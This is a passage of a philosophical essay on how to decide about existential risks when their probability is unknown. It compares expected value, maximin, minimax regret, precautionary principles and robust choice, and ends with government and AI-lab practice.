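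Häggström's better reply is that the risk is large. In a footnote to *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he denied making arguments like Pascal's and put the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with engineers' warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* disaster, likewise says that the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. If the risk is anywhere near 10%, nobody needs Pascal's reasoning to take it seriously. But forecasters disagree widely about that number, and a large risk doesn't mean that the next research project has a large chance of preventing the catastrophe.

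Häggström's remaining reply was that he wanted only a moderate effort and believed other advocates did too. Munthe doubted this, since Bostrom had called for making existential risk a global priority. Even if it was true, Munthe wanted to know what justified moderation when the possible loss seems to outweigh everything else. In a Swedish review of the book, the philosopher Lars Bergström (2016) noticed a similar tension. He wrote that Häggström seems to think we should put nearly all our resources into reducing the chance of extinction, but also resists this conclusion because it could demand too great a sacrifice from people alive today.

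Häggström strongly resists some conclusions of this kind, as an example in the book shows. As Debunking Denialism describes it, a US president learns of a one-in-a-million chance that a lunatic in Germany will set off a doomsday weapon, and could prevent this by killing everyone in the country with nuclear weapons. On Bostrom's figure for future people, bombing Germany would save 10 billion lives on average and kill about 80 million. Häggström would not do it, because he thinks some acts are wrong whatever their expected value. Most people would agree. But this objection doesn't limit spending on research, because taxing people to pay for it isn't wrong in the way that mass murder is. To justify a limit on the taxes, he would have to say how much we can ask of people now for the sake of people who may never exist.

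### Can we ignore very small probabilities?

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour imagines a descendant of Pascal who always chooses the action with the highest expected value. A stranger in a pub tells him that a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will kill everyone. The stranger says that the brewery that makes his beer also develops vaccines, and that it needs another £2 to keep the electricity on at its vaccine plant. If Pascal's descendant buys him a pint, the stranger says, humanity will survive.

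Pascal thinks the story about the disease has a one-in-a-billion chance of being true, and that if it is, the pint has a one-in-a-million chance of making the difference. The combined chance is one in a quadrillion (a million billion). But perhaps ten quadrillion people could live on Earth over the next billion years, so the pint would save ten lives on average. Pascal objects that humanity is 99% likely to die out early anyway, which reduces the benefit to a tenth of a life. The stranger replies that this is still worth 200 days, and Pascal buys the pint. The figure should be 2,000 days, since the stranger counts an average life as 20,000.

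The stranger warns Pascal that he will face this problem for the rest of his life, even if nobody tries to trick him. If he drives to one shop, for example, he might crash into a diplomat who was about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that he can tell an equally silly story about the other shop, whose bright orange packaging might put a future leader in a bad temper and lead to a rash decision. The stranger replies that the two risks are unlikely to be exactly equal, and that even the smallest difference should determine where Pascal shops.

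The stranger is probably right that the chances differ, but Pascal has no good reason to think either shop is more dangerous. He could try to find out. With ten quadrillion lives at stake, he might think it worth spending the rest of his life on the question, so the black hole challenge can arise from a choice between two shops.

An obvious solution is to ignore every probability below a certain level, which risk analysts call a *de minimis* rule. If the level were one in a million, Pascal could refuse to hand over his £2. Häggström agrees that some risks must be too small to worry about. His example is crossing a street, which might start a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped start the First World War. He still crosses streets, although he guesses that the chance is greater than 1 in 10³⁰.

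Häggström is much less sure about an AI system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Such a system would kill 8,000 people on average, which seems far too many for a commercial product. But philosophers still disagree about whether to trust calculations that multiply a very small probability by a very large loss. He takes the figure seriously but does not treat it as enough to forbid the product.

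Any threshold is also somewhat arbitrary. *Pascal's mugging*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a critic can always ask why the threshold isn't ten times higher or lower. Arbitrariness alone may not be a serious objection, since speed limits are also arbitrary and people are better off with them.

A more serious problem is that the answer depends on how people divide up a risk. The forum entry gives the example of a 1 in 100 risk per century, which is only about 1 in 5 billion per minute. If the threshold for action were one in a million, a government that planned a week at a time would act on this risk (about 1 in 520,000 per week), but one that planned a day at a time would ignore it (about 1 in 3.7 million per day). People can also divide up a risk by its causes. If each of a hundred laboratories adds a risk of 1 in 2 million, each can call its own risk negligible,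 but together they add 1 in 20,000.

The rule could require people to add up a risk over the whole life of a policy, but then almost any risk would count if the policy lasted long enough. A risk of one in a billion per year reaches one in a million after a thousand years. The same difficulty affects efforts to reduce a risk. Suppose a thousand research projects would together lower the chance of extinction by one in 10,000. Each contributes one in 10 million on average, so a funder who applied the threshold to each project separately would reject them all.

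Häggström gives a similar warning about larger risks. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept from continued AI development, and puts his own at 2%. He thinks this risk may be worth accepting because AI might protect us from other dangers. But if companies treated 2% as an acceptable risk for each new model, the chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98³⁵, or about 49%. Such a limit makes sense only if it covers all releases together.

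Some writers set conditions on the outcome instead of the probability, so that people have to consider a danger only if it could cause, for example, an irreversible catastrophe. Munthe notes that this does not exclude extinction or eternal torment in hell. Others might look at where a probability comes from. If astronomers calculate from years of observations that an asteroid has a 1 in 10 million chance of hitting the Earth, it seems wrong to dismiss their figure along with a stranger's story about a brewery. The source of each probability is a better reason for treating the two differently than its size. But many of the risks people worry about lie between these two cases, and we still have to decide how much to spend on studying them.

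### When is an option good enough?

In his own theory of precaution, Munthe treats the search for more evidence as a decision like any other. For a new crop that would let farmers use less pesticide but might damage ecosystems, he imagines ten options, O0 to O9. O0 is to use the crop now, O9 is never to use it, and the options in between involve more and more research before the final decision.

One way to compare them is to give larger possible harms extra weight. Munthe rejects this because an ultimate harm would get the most weight, which would make the black hole stronger. He thinks it more promising to ask whether one option is good enough, given everything at stake. If O5 is, then O0 to O4 are irresponsible, because society could have chosen a reasonable amount of research and did not. O6 to O9 cost too much, because O5 was already good enough. Society should therefore do the research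 in O5 and then decide, even though it could have learned more.

How much research is reasonable also depends on what alternatives people already have. If there is no treatment for a serious disease, doctors should accept a new drug after relatively little testing. Some testing is still needed, since the side effects could be worse than the disease. If a decent treatment already exists, patients lose less by waiting, so doctors can insist on more evidence.

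It is hard to say what makes an option good enough. Munthe uses two examples to argue that a good enough option isn't always a compromise between the available ones. In the first, everyone already lives to 300, and a technology with unclear risks might extend that to 400 or 500. All the options are more than good enough, so hardly any additional risk is worth taking. In the second, the life expectancies are 30, 40 and 50. None of them is good enough, and 40 doesn't become acceptable just because it is in the middle.

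Existential risks create a further problem for compromises. If one possible loss outweighs everything else, there is no middle ground, and the only option that looks good enough is to devote all resources to avoiding it.

Munthe therefore prefers an absolute standard, one that stays the same whatever the stakes. Once society had met it, further spending on the risk would be much harder to justify. People would not have to give up clean drinking water, or the fight against antibiotic resistance, to pay for a possible escape to another star. But he has not worked out what the standard should be. His closest description, in his slides, is an acceptable mix of risks and chances, relative to what the people affected could lose or gain.

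Anyone who believes that nothing can outweigh an ultimate harm will reject this solution, because for them no option is good enough while some chance of the harm remains. Munthe therefore needs an independent reason to think they are wrong, and his example of clean water suggests one. People who would die without clean water have a claim to help, and it is hard to justify letting them die for a reduction in risk that nobody can measure and that may be zero. This is a good reason to think there is a limit somewhere, but it doesn't show whether society should spend 1% or 20% of its income on existential risks.

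The limit on the value of information gives a more definite answer for the crop. If the crop's benefits are worth $1 billion, society can rule out any option whose research and delay would cost more than that, without defining "good enough". This answers part of the black hole challenge, but it doesn't settle whether to choose O3 or O5 when both cost less than $1 billion.

The limit no longer holds if farmers elsewhere would plant the crop anyway, or if people need it to prevent a famine. It also hardly restricts spending on a natural threat if the only complete protection is moving to another star.

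### Deciding in advance when to stop

Munthe finds a practical solution slightly more promising. He points out that an ideal rule can fail because of how people respond to it. A good rule therefore has to allow for human weaknesses without losing its purpose. For example, if a company requires long and unique passwords, its employees may write them down where others can find them, but the passwords are useless if it lets employees use "qwerty12345" for everything.

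He thinks two facts support deciding in advance when to stop. People are more willing to start a long and demanding project if it has a concrete plan, including conditions for ending it. Once they have started, they tend to find new reasons to continue unless they have already agreed on an end. He therefore expects that, without stopping points, people will do almost nothing about existential risks, because the size of the task paralyses them, and will spend too much on less serious risks once they have begun.

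Munthe allows the stopping points to be partly arbitrary because their purpose is practical. They only need to work reasonably well, so a five-year limit on a research programme, for example, only has to be a sensible length of time. This makes them easier to defend than a *de minimis* threshold, which is supposed to separate the risks that matter from those that don't. It is a serious problem for such a threshold if a risk falls below it when we count in days but not when we count in weeks.

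Munthe cites no psychological studies of the tendency to continue and relies on readers to think of examples from their own lives, which many will be able to do. Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when someone keeps putting money into a failing project because of what they have already spent. It is less clear that the concept applies to research on dangers, where continuing may be sensible.

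The search for asteroids fits Munthe's description in some ways. It had a definite target and a deadline, and Congress added a harder target before astronomers had met the first. But smaller asteroids can also do great damage, so Congress may have had a good reason to add it. The scientists who gave up their hopes of making mirror bacteria are evidence against him, since they stopped without reaching any deadline.

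His claim about paralysis is harder to test. Some people devote a great deal of effort to existential risks, which seems to count against it. Munthe answers that they tend to spend irrational amounts of time on a few arbitrarily chosen risks and have trouble convincing anyone else. If he treats doing nothing as paralysis and doing a lot as irrationality, it is hard to see what behaviour would count against his view. People may also do little because they doubt that a risk is real or expect another country to pay for reducing it, and a stopping point would not solve either problem.

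Even if Munthe is right about the psychology, he has shown only that stopping points are useful. A doctor may be right to prescribe a shorter course of treatment because her patient would never finish the ideal one, but that doesn't make the shorter course long enough. Similarly, if an ultimate harm did outweigh everything else, a limit on spending might be the best that people could manage, but they would still be doing less than they should.

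A stopping point also needs a rule for what happens if the research ends without an answer. Suppose a panel has five years and $1 billion to find out whether a new organism is dangerous, and at the end it still doesn't know. If nobody may release the organism without evidence that it is safe, society loses only the organism's benefits when the research stops. If companies may release it unless the panel has found a danger, the whole world could be exposed to the risk because the panel ran out of time. Stopping research on an asteroid doesn't change the danger, and a government still has to decide whether to pay for a defence.

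## Which rule should decide when the probability stays unknown?

When research on a danger ends without an answer, somebody still has to decide whether to go ahead. To compare decision rules, consider again the technology that brings a benefit of 100 if it is safe and a loss of 1,000,000 if it proves catastrophic. Society can use it or abstain, and scientists can say only that p, the probability of catastrophe, is between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 100.

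| | The technology is safe | The technology is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| Use it | 100 | −1,000,000 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 |

Some decision rules don't use probabilities, so they can be applied when the probability is unknown. But anyone who follows them has to treat a remote danger exactly like a likely one.

### Expected value with an uncertain probability

Using the technology has an expected value of 99 if p is 1 in a million and −9,901 if p is 1 in 100. The break-even probability is about 1 in 10,000. Someone who refuses to narrow the range of p therefore cannot use expected value to decide whether to use the technology.

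She could settle on a single credence instead. The midpoint of the range is about 1 in 200, which gives an expected value of about −4,900. Or she might think p is equally likely to fall in each tenfold step of the range, so that it is as likely to lie between one in a million and 1 in 100,000 as between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Her average would then be about 1 in 920, and the expected value about −990. Either way, she should abstain. The high end of the range matters most because a 1 in 100 chance adds ten thousand times as much expected loss as a one-in-a-million chance. If she thought p had to be one of those two figures, she should use the technology only if she gave the higher one less than about a 1% chance of being right.

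Expected value lets her weigh the benefits against the danger and change her mind when the evidence changes. But an optimist who puts p at 1 in 50,000 gets an expected value of 80 and goes ahead. If the evidence doesn't narrow the original range, nobody can show that his number is wrong.

Another approach is to keep the range and judge each option by its worst expected value. That is −9,901 for using the technology and 0 for abstaining, so society should abstain. A less cautious version takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected values. Society would still abstain unless it gave the worst value less than about 1% of the weight. But someone has to choose that weight, and they can't derive it from evidence about the technology.

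The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks people may reasonably give worse outcomes extra weight even when they know the probabilities. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) imagines someone choosing between music school and law school. She has a 10% chance of succeeding as a musician, which would be worth 10 to her, and a 99% chance of succeeding as a lawyer, which would be worth 1. Failure at either would be worth 0. Music has the slightly higher expected value, 1 against 0.99. But she has only one life, and a cautious person might weight each success by the square of its probability, which would make music worth 0.1 and law 0.98.

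If society is cautious in the same way, it should weight the technology's success by (1 − p)² instead of 1 − p. For small p, this roughly doubles the weight on catastrophe and lowers the break-even probability to about 1 in 20,000. That is still inside the range, so society needs a better estimate of p. Abstaining would be right across the whole range only if society gave the catastrophe about a hundred times its normal weight.

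Buchak also thinks that when we choose for people whose attitude to risk we don't know, such as future people, we should presume they are as cautious as a reasonable person could be. She concludes that we should accept very costly limits on human activity to reduce the risk of a climate disaster, even if that risk is fairly small.

### Maximin

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of using the technology is −1,000,000 and the worst outcome of abstaining is 0, so under this rule society should abstain. People can apply the rule without estimating probabilities or putting numbers on the outcomes, as long as they can rank them. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* connects rules of this kind with the maxim "Live to fight another day". The maxim applies most clearly to extinction, because nobody would be left to recover from it.

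But maximin can also lead to absurd choices. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker with a terrible job who could take a wonderful one in Chicago. She would have to fly there, and the plane might crash, so under maximin she should stay in New York. Similarly, society would have to give up the technology even if p were one in a trillion and the benefit were a thousand times larger.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet conditions he adapted from John Rawls. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, he requires that people can't know how likely the outcomes are, or can estimate this only very unreliably. They must also care relatively little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees. The options they reject must have outcomes that are both unacceptable and realistic. Gardiner gives buying insurance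 as an everyday example.

The technology in the table meets some of these conditions more clearly than others. Its worst outcome is unacceptable, and it is realistic if scientists can describe how it might happen. The estimate of p is insecure, since the top of the range is ten thousand times the bottom, but people know that p is no higher than 1 in 100. Whether they care little about the 100 depends on what the technology does, since a cure for malaria would be much harder to give up than a slightly better food colouring.

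In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions apply only when the decision is easy. If the technology were worth 0.5 instead of 100, its break-even probability would be 1 in 2 million, below the entire range, so people who maximise expected value would abstain too. Such cases give no reason to prefer maximin to other rules when a precaution requires giving up a large benefit. In *There is no core to precaution*, Thalos (2009) doubts that any single rule can capture what careful people do, and uses navigation practices to illustrate how varied precaution is.

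### Minimax regret

Someone who would feel foolish for giving up a harmless technology might prefer minimax regret. Regret is the difference between what society gets and the best it could have got in the same circumstances. Society's regret is 100 if it abstains from a technology that was safe, and 1,000,000 if it uses one that was catastrophic. Under this rule, society chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret, which is again to abstain.

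Hansson gives an example in which this rule and maximin lead to different choices. A lake seems to be dying, and nobody fully understands why. People could add iron acetate, which would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Some scientists think the chemical would save the lake, some think the lake will recover without it, and some think the lake will die either way. Hansson gives the death of the lake a value of −12 and the harm to animals a value of −5.

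| | The chemical would save the lake | The lake will recover anyway | The lake will die anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the chemical | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Under maximin, people should do nothing, because the worst outcome of doing nothing is −12 and the worst outcome of adding the chemical is −17. Under minimax regret, they should add the chemical, because that would leave them at most 5 worse off than the other choice, while doing nothing could leave them 7 worse off. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it takes account of lost benefits. Hansson prefers maximin because he thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcomes.

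Minimax regret also has the odd feature that an official could change the decision just by adding a bad option to the list. Suppose people could use a second chemical that does 8 units of harm to animals and saves the lake only if it would die with or without iron acetate. The greatest possible regret from adding iron acetate rises from 5 to 9, because its outcome of −17 is now compared with the second chemical's −8. The greatest possible regret is still 7 for doing nothing, and it is 15 for the second chemical. So people should now do nothing instead of adding iron acetate.

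### Precautionary principles

Governments more often appeal to a precautionary principle than to a formal rule such as maximin. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, they agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. In the 1998 Wingspread statement, a group of scientists, lawyers, officials and environmentalists went further. They called for precautions even before cause and effect are fully established, and put the burden of proof on whoever proposes a potentially harmful activity.

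Under the Rio wording, a government can't use the width of the range as an excuse to ignore the danger. But it still has to decide whether giving up the 100 is cost-effective, which requires some idea of p. Under a stronger principle, it should abstain from the technology until someone shows that it is safe. Steel describes a common objection to precautionary principles, which he calls the dilemma. According to this objection, weak principles are trivial because no sensible person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, and strong ones contradict themselves because precautions can also cause serious harm.

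In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, Read defends a strong version for threats with no clear upper limit on how bad they could be. He argues that the less we know about such a threat, the more urgently we should act, because ignorance leaves more room for the worst case. If the range in the example widened to between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10, and someone still spread her credence evenly over each factor of ten, her average would rise from about 1 in 920 to about 1 in 140. It would rise even though the range widened equally in both directions, because the higher probabilities add much more to the average than the lower ones take away. However, this depends on how she spreads her credence. New uncertainty that came only from a suspicion that the technology was safer than it looked would be a reason to worry less.

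Steel answers the dilemma by making precautions proportional to the threat. A precaution must be not only efficient but also consistent, meaning that the version of the principle that supports it must not also count against it. For example, the version "do nothing that has a one-in-a-million chance or more of causing a catastrophe" supports abstaining and doesn't count against it, because abstaining is safe in the table. Steel uses the 2003 invasion of Iraq to show what consistency excludes. If no version could consistently recommend the invasion, nobody could use the principle to justify it.

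### Putting catastrophe first

The philosopher Paul Bartha has worked with Tyler DesRoches and with Steel on a mathematical version of the precautionary principle. They give each outcome two values instead of one. The first is −1 if the outcome is a catastrophe and 0 if it isn't, and the second measures ordinary benefits and costs. As Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, sets out the rule, people should choose option B over option A if

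P(catastrophe | B) < P(catastrophe | A)

They compare ordinary expected values only if these probabilities are equal. In a radio interview with Farha Guerrero (2026), *In Conversation with Dr. Paul Bartha*, Bartha illustrated the idea with someone who insists on living within five kilometres of her university. She first checks whether a flat is close enough, and considers how nice it is only when two flats are equal in this respect.

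Under this rule, society should abstain from the technology. It doesn't need to know p, only that p is above zero, which is the chance of catastrophe from abstaining. Bartha says the rule fits the way people think when they refuse to gamble with something, whatever they might gain. He cites an Indigenous leader in British Columbia who said that nothing would persuade his people to accept the risk of a proposed oil pipeline.

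The rule doesn't always require a ban. If the catastrophe is the loss of a viable old-growth forest, Bartha would let loggers continue until further cutting started to raise the chance of that loss.

But if using the technology raised the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion, no ordinary benefit, however large, could justify it. Stefánsson doubts that we should value things this way. He accepts that the rule may still work well in practice when calculating exact probabilities would be futile.

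Bartha and his colleagues rule out accepting any increase in the chance of catastrophe in return for a better chance of ordinary benefits. An earlier argument by Stefánsson helps explain why. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2019), he argued that versions of the principle that allow at least some of these trade-offs lead people either to choose in circles or to reach different conclusions depending on whether they consider decisions separately or together. For example, a regulator might approve each of several chemicals but reject the whole set, even though the chemicals don't interact. Bartha and his colleagues avoid this problem by ruling out the trade-off.

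In his later paper, Stefánsson criticises the sharp line between catastrophes and everything else. Suppose officials count 10,000 patients in intensive care as a catastrophe, and all the experts they trust expect at most 9,999 without a lockdown. A large enough economic benefit could then justify not locking down. But if one unreliable expert predicts 10,000, and there is any chance that he is right, no economic benefit could justify that choice. The officials would thus treat one extra patient as extremely important. Stefánsson argues that making the line vague can lead people to choose in circles or leave them with no permissible option.

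He grants for the sake of argument that "extinct" may be a different kind of outcome from "almost extinct". But the problem returns if catastrophes include the loss of *almost* everything of value, as in Munthe's definition, because someone has to decide how much counts as almost everything. Bartha told Guerrero that his more recent models have no sharp line and treat each additional death as a small catastrophe. That makes the arbitrary number less important, but people would then have to refuse every ordinary benefit that added even slightly to the expected number of deaths. Bartha said the work was at an early stage and that he would hesitate to apply it directly.

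### Choosing something that works well enough

Robust choice means looking for an option that does acceptably under many assumptions, rather than the best option under one. An analyst might calculate the expected value of each option for several values of p. Here the options also include a contained version of the technology, which gains only 60 if it is safe but loses only 1,000 if it fails.

| Probability of failure | Use without containment | Abstain | Use with containment |
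|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 99 | 0 | 60 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 90 | 0 | 60 |
| 1 in 10,000 | Just below 0 | 0 | 60 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −900 | 0 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | −9,901 | 0 | 49 |

If containment isn't available and any result of at least 0 is acceptable, abstaining is acceptable in all five cases and unrestricted use in only two, so society should abstain. But if only a result of at least 50 is acceptable, perhaps because people urgently need what the technology provides, abstaining isn't acceptable in any case and unrestricted use is still acceptable in two, so society should use the technology. The verdict depends on what people regard as good enough, which Munthe also found hard to define.

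It also depends on which cases the analyst lists. If she listed ten evenly spaced probabilities from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, unrestricted use would fail in all of them. Counting the cases in which an option succeeds can amount to treating them as equally likely, even though the method was supposed to avoid probabilities. In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad (2022) discuss whether this approach, called "robust satisficing", depends on hidden probabilities in this way. They also ask why someone who cares about robustness should settle for an acceptable option instead of looking for the most robust one.

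The method is most useful when it leads people to look for new options. Using the technology with containment is worth at least 49 across the whole range of p, so society no longer needs to know p. Someone who puts avoiding catastrophe first could accept this option too, if she doesn't count a loss of 1,000 as a catastrophe.

Engineers often work this way. In *On strategies for risk management and decision making under uncertainty*, Gutfraind (2023) collected more than 110 strategies for dealing with uncertainty, many of which don't require a precise forecast. They include layered defences, contingency plans and parts that break first to protect more important ones. He had earlier found that experts in counter-terrorism and electrical engineering used very similar methods. Such strategies are less common in formal risk management, where probabilistic methods still predominate, according to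 Kutej and Rass (2026) in *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*.

For existential risks, however, people may not know whether containment would work. If the technology had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the top of the range, and containment then had a 1 in 100 chance of failing too, the chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 10,000. The contained version would have an expected value of about −50 instead of 49. Adamala and colleagues opposed making mirror bacteria partly because they didn't trust any safeguard enough.

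### How credible must a warning be?

Before applying any of these rules, people have to decide which dangers to include in the table. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that a danger must be at least minimally plausible before it justifies precautions. Henry Shue, also a philosopher, calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement".

Huw Price argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His slogan for this rule is "big bang, low bar". In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, which grew out of an earlier paper with Matthew Connolly, he compares the rule to how institutions allow for different kinds of mistake. Emergency doctors examine many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because missing a real one could be fatal. Criminal courts demand strong evidence from the prosecution because they especially want to avoid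 convicting an innocent person.

The *Challenger* disaster shows the danger of requiring too much evidence of a risk before acting on it. The night before the launch in 1986, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters warned that cold weather could make their rubber seals fail. The company at first recommended a delay, but its managers overruled the engineers after NASA officials objected. The seals failed and seven people died. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, whereas engineers questioned by the physicist Richard Feynman put it at about 1 in 100.

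Price suggests commercial aviation as a very rough guide to how much risk to accept from AI that might destroy humanity. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk of a serious accident is about 1 in 10 million per flight, which he treats as an upper limit on acceptable risk. Even the table's lowest estimate for the technology is ten times as high, so society should take the danger seriously and not use the technology yet.

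At a risk of 1 in 10 million, however, the technology's expected loss would be 0.1, compared with a benefit of almost 100. It isn't clear why society should refuse the technology then, unless it has a reason to demand more safety than expected value requires. The aviation figure is also for a single flight, and people would have to decide whether the limit for a new technology applied to each use, each year or its entire history.

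Price's rule is more convincing as a reason to investigate a warning than as a reason to act on it. He criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* for dismissing warnings about existential risk from AI, because he thinks dismissing such a danger requires very strong evidence. But someone who took the warnings seriously could still conclude that a particular restriction would do more harm than good.

### When abstaining is dangerous too

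So far in this example, society has had a safe option. Now suppose the technology would also protect people from a natural pandemic that could otherwise kill everyone. Scientists put the chance of that pandemic, q, between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 1,000. For simplicity, assume that the technology can't be catastrophic in the same circumstances in which people would need it.

| | Neither danger is real | The technology is catastrophic | The pandemic happens unless society uses the technology |
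|---|---|---|---|
| Use it | 100 | −1,000,000 | 100 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | −1,000,000 |

Several rules that gave a clear answer before now give none, or give a strange one.

| Rule | When abstaining is safe | When abstaining is also dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, one credence | Use only if p is below about 1 in 10,000 | Use only if p is less than about 1 in 10,000 above q |
| Expected value, whole range | No answer | No answer |
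| Worst expected value in the range | Abstain | Abstain |
| Maximin | Abstain | Tie |
| Minimax regret | Abstain | Use |
| Strong precautionary principle | Abstain | Both options forbidden |
| Catastrophe first | Abstain | No answer without knowing whether p or q is higher |
| Robust choice, at least 0 acceptable | Abstain | Use |

Under maximin the options tie, because each could lead to a loss of 1,000,000. A common way to break such a tie is to compare the next-worst outcomes. Society would then use the technology, since 100 is better than 0, even if scientists found that p was 1 in 100 and q was only 1 in a million. Minimax regret leads to the same choice, and again a trivial benefit of 100 settles a decision about survival, because the greatest possible regret is 1,000,000 for using the technology and 1,000,100 for abstaining.

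The result under robust choice also changes, because abstaining now has an expected value below 0 everywhere in the range. But if society would accept any expected value down to −1,000, abstaining would again be acceptable in every case and unrestricted use would not.

When using a technology and abstaining from it might both be catastrophic, a strong precautionary principle forbids both, which is known as the precautionary paradox. Sunstein argues in *Precautions & nature* that this makes the strongest forms of the principle incoherent. They can look coherent if people notice only one danger at a time.

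The philosopher Per Sandin suggests avoiding the paradox by applying the principle only to the danger under discussion. Giving antibiotics to surgical patients is a precaution against infection, even though it may also encourage resistant bacteria. Steel replies that there is no good reason to ignore resistance when deciding how doctors should prescribe antibiotics.

Read thinks people should ask what is precautionary on balance. Someone who always stays home to avoid traffic accidents will damage her health through lack of exercise, so staying in isn't the cautious choice. The advice is sensible, but people know a lot about traffic and exercise. They can't make even a rough comparison of p and q, which they would need to judge whether the technology or the pandemic is more dangerous.

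Steel's requirement of consistency helps if the evidence for one danger is stronger. Here, a version that forbids only options with a possible risk above 1 in 500 would rule out the technology but not abstaining. If q could also be as high as 1 in 100, no such threshold would rule out one option without the other. Steel points out that a minimum threshold for taking dangers seriously doesn't remove the paradox either, because the harm from a precaution may also exceed that threshold.

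Someone who puts avoiding catastrophe first would need to know only which danger is more likely, not the exact figures. Steel and Bartha (2023), in *Trade‐offs and the precautionary principle*, extend the model to spending on several possible catastrophes. Bartha described a related calculation to Guerrero, in which a country that exports fossil fuels chooses a climate target. A stricter target makes a climate catastrophe less likely but may make an economic one more likely. The country should keep tightening the target until the next step would raise the chance of economic catastrophe as much as it lowered the chance of climate catastrophe. This answers the paradox coherently, but the country needs to know how quickly both probabilities change as the target tightens.

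*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp) uses the term "response risk" for the possibility that people who study existential risk will recommend something that does humanity more harm than good. For example, a system that could push asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it. If natural impacts were rare enough and a hostile government was likely enough to get control of the system, people would be safer without it. Response risk means that the row of the table that looks safe may contain a catastrophe that nobody has written down.

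Cremer and Kemp want researchers to state their assumptions, use a wider range of methods and let more people help judge the risks. This could help, since the people who design a precaution may overlook how it would affect others. But a wider group might also overlook a danger, and doing less because of response risk could leave a real threat in place. Someone still has to compare the risks of responding with those of not responding.

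### What better evidence would not settle

When abstaining is safe and p could be as high as 1 in 100, most of these rules favor abstaining. This holds for spreading credence across the range, maximin, minimax regret and a strong precautionary principle. To justify using the technology, someone would have to be almost certain that p was near the low end or think that a result of 0 wasn't good enough. A well-contained version of the technology could satisfy many people who follow different rules, even if they never agreed on p.

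Now suppose scientists establish that p is exactly one in a million. People who maximise expected value would use the technology, since it is now worth 99. Buchak's cautious decision-maker would use it too, valuing it at 98. People who follow maximin or minimax regret, or who put avoiding catastrophe first, would still abstain. They all know the same facts, but they disagree about whether an ordinary benefit can ever make up for a chance of catastrophe and, if it can, how large the benefit has to be.

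Buchak thinks people are unlikely to converge on one attitude to risk, even if they agree about every probability and the value of every outcome. Someone choosing a career can follow her own attitude, but a government deciding about a risk of extinction has to choose for everyone, including people who would accept the risk and people who would refuse it whatever the possible gain.

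## How have governments and laboratories decided with the gap still open?

Governments and companies rarely name the decision rule they follow. Instead, they decide who has to prove that something is dangerous or safe, how much evidence is enough, and when to stop looking. If there isn't enough evidence, the side that didn't have to prove anything prevails, so these choices can determine the outcome as firmly as maximin or expected value would.

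### The US government's assessment

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The act required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal disaster agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, according to RAND (2024), the research organisation that carried it out. As quoted in *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), the act defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, and a global catastrophic risk as one that could significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. Because Congress defined existential risk as extinction, the assessors did not have to argue about what makes the future valuable.

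RAND assessed asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change and artificial intelligence. *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*, a summary of the results, reports that the scope, likelihood and consequences of some of these hazards are much better understood than those of others. RAND estimated likelihood and consequences only where that was feasible. It also described what causes each risk, what is uncertain about it, whether it is likely to change over the next decade, and what might reduce it.

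An official can use such a description even without a probability. If she learns that a risk is rising because a technology is spreading faster than governments can coordinate, she knows what to watch and who to talk to. She still can't tell whether to spend $1 million or $1 billion. But without a number, no one can multiply a guess by eight billion lives and treat the result as a finding.

RAND recommended more federally funded research to reduce the uncertainty, and plans and strategies for a risk when adequate evidence supports its assessment. This is reasonable for asteroids, where a survey can supply the evidence. For the least understood hazards, it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants protection, because officials would keep doing research until the evidence was adequate. The recommendation doesn't define "adequate" or set a deadline for deciding without such evidence. Some measures,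 such as a food stockpile that would help after several kinds of disaster, don't need to wait for it.

Even an act like this is unusual. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article "To prevent global catastrophe, governments must first admit there's a problem" calls it a blueprint for other countries and argues that no government is yet making a systematic effort to understand these risks.

### Treating a model as dangerous until tests show otherwise

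AI developers have to decide whether to train and release each new model, so they can't leave the question open in the same way. Several have written down in advance which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI first published its version, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. A model reaches the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets given only a broad goal.

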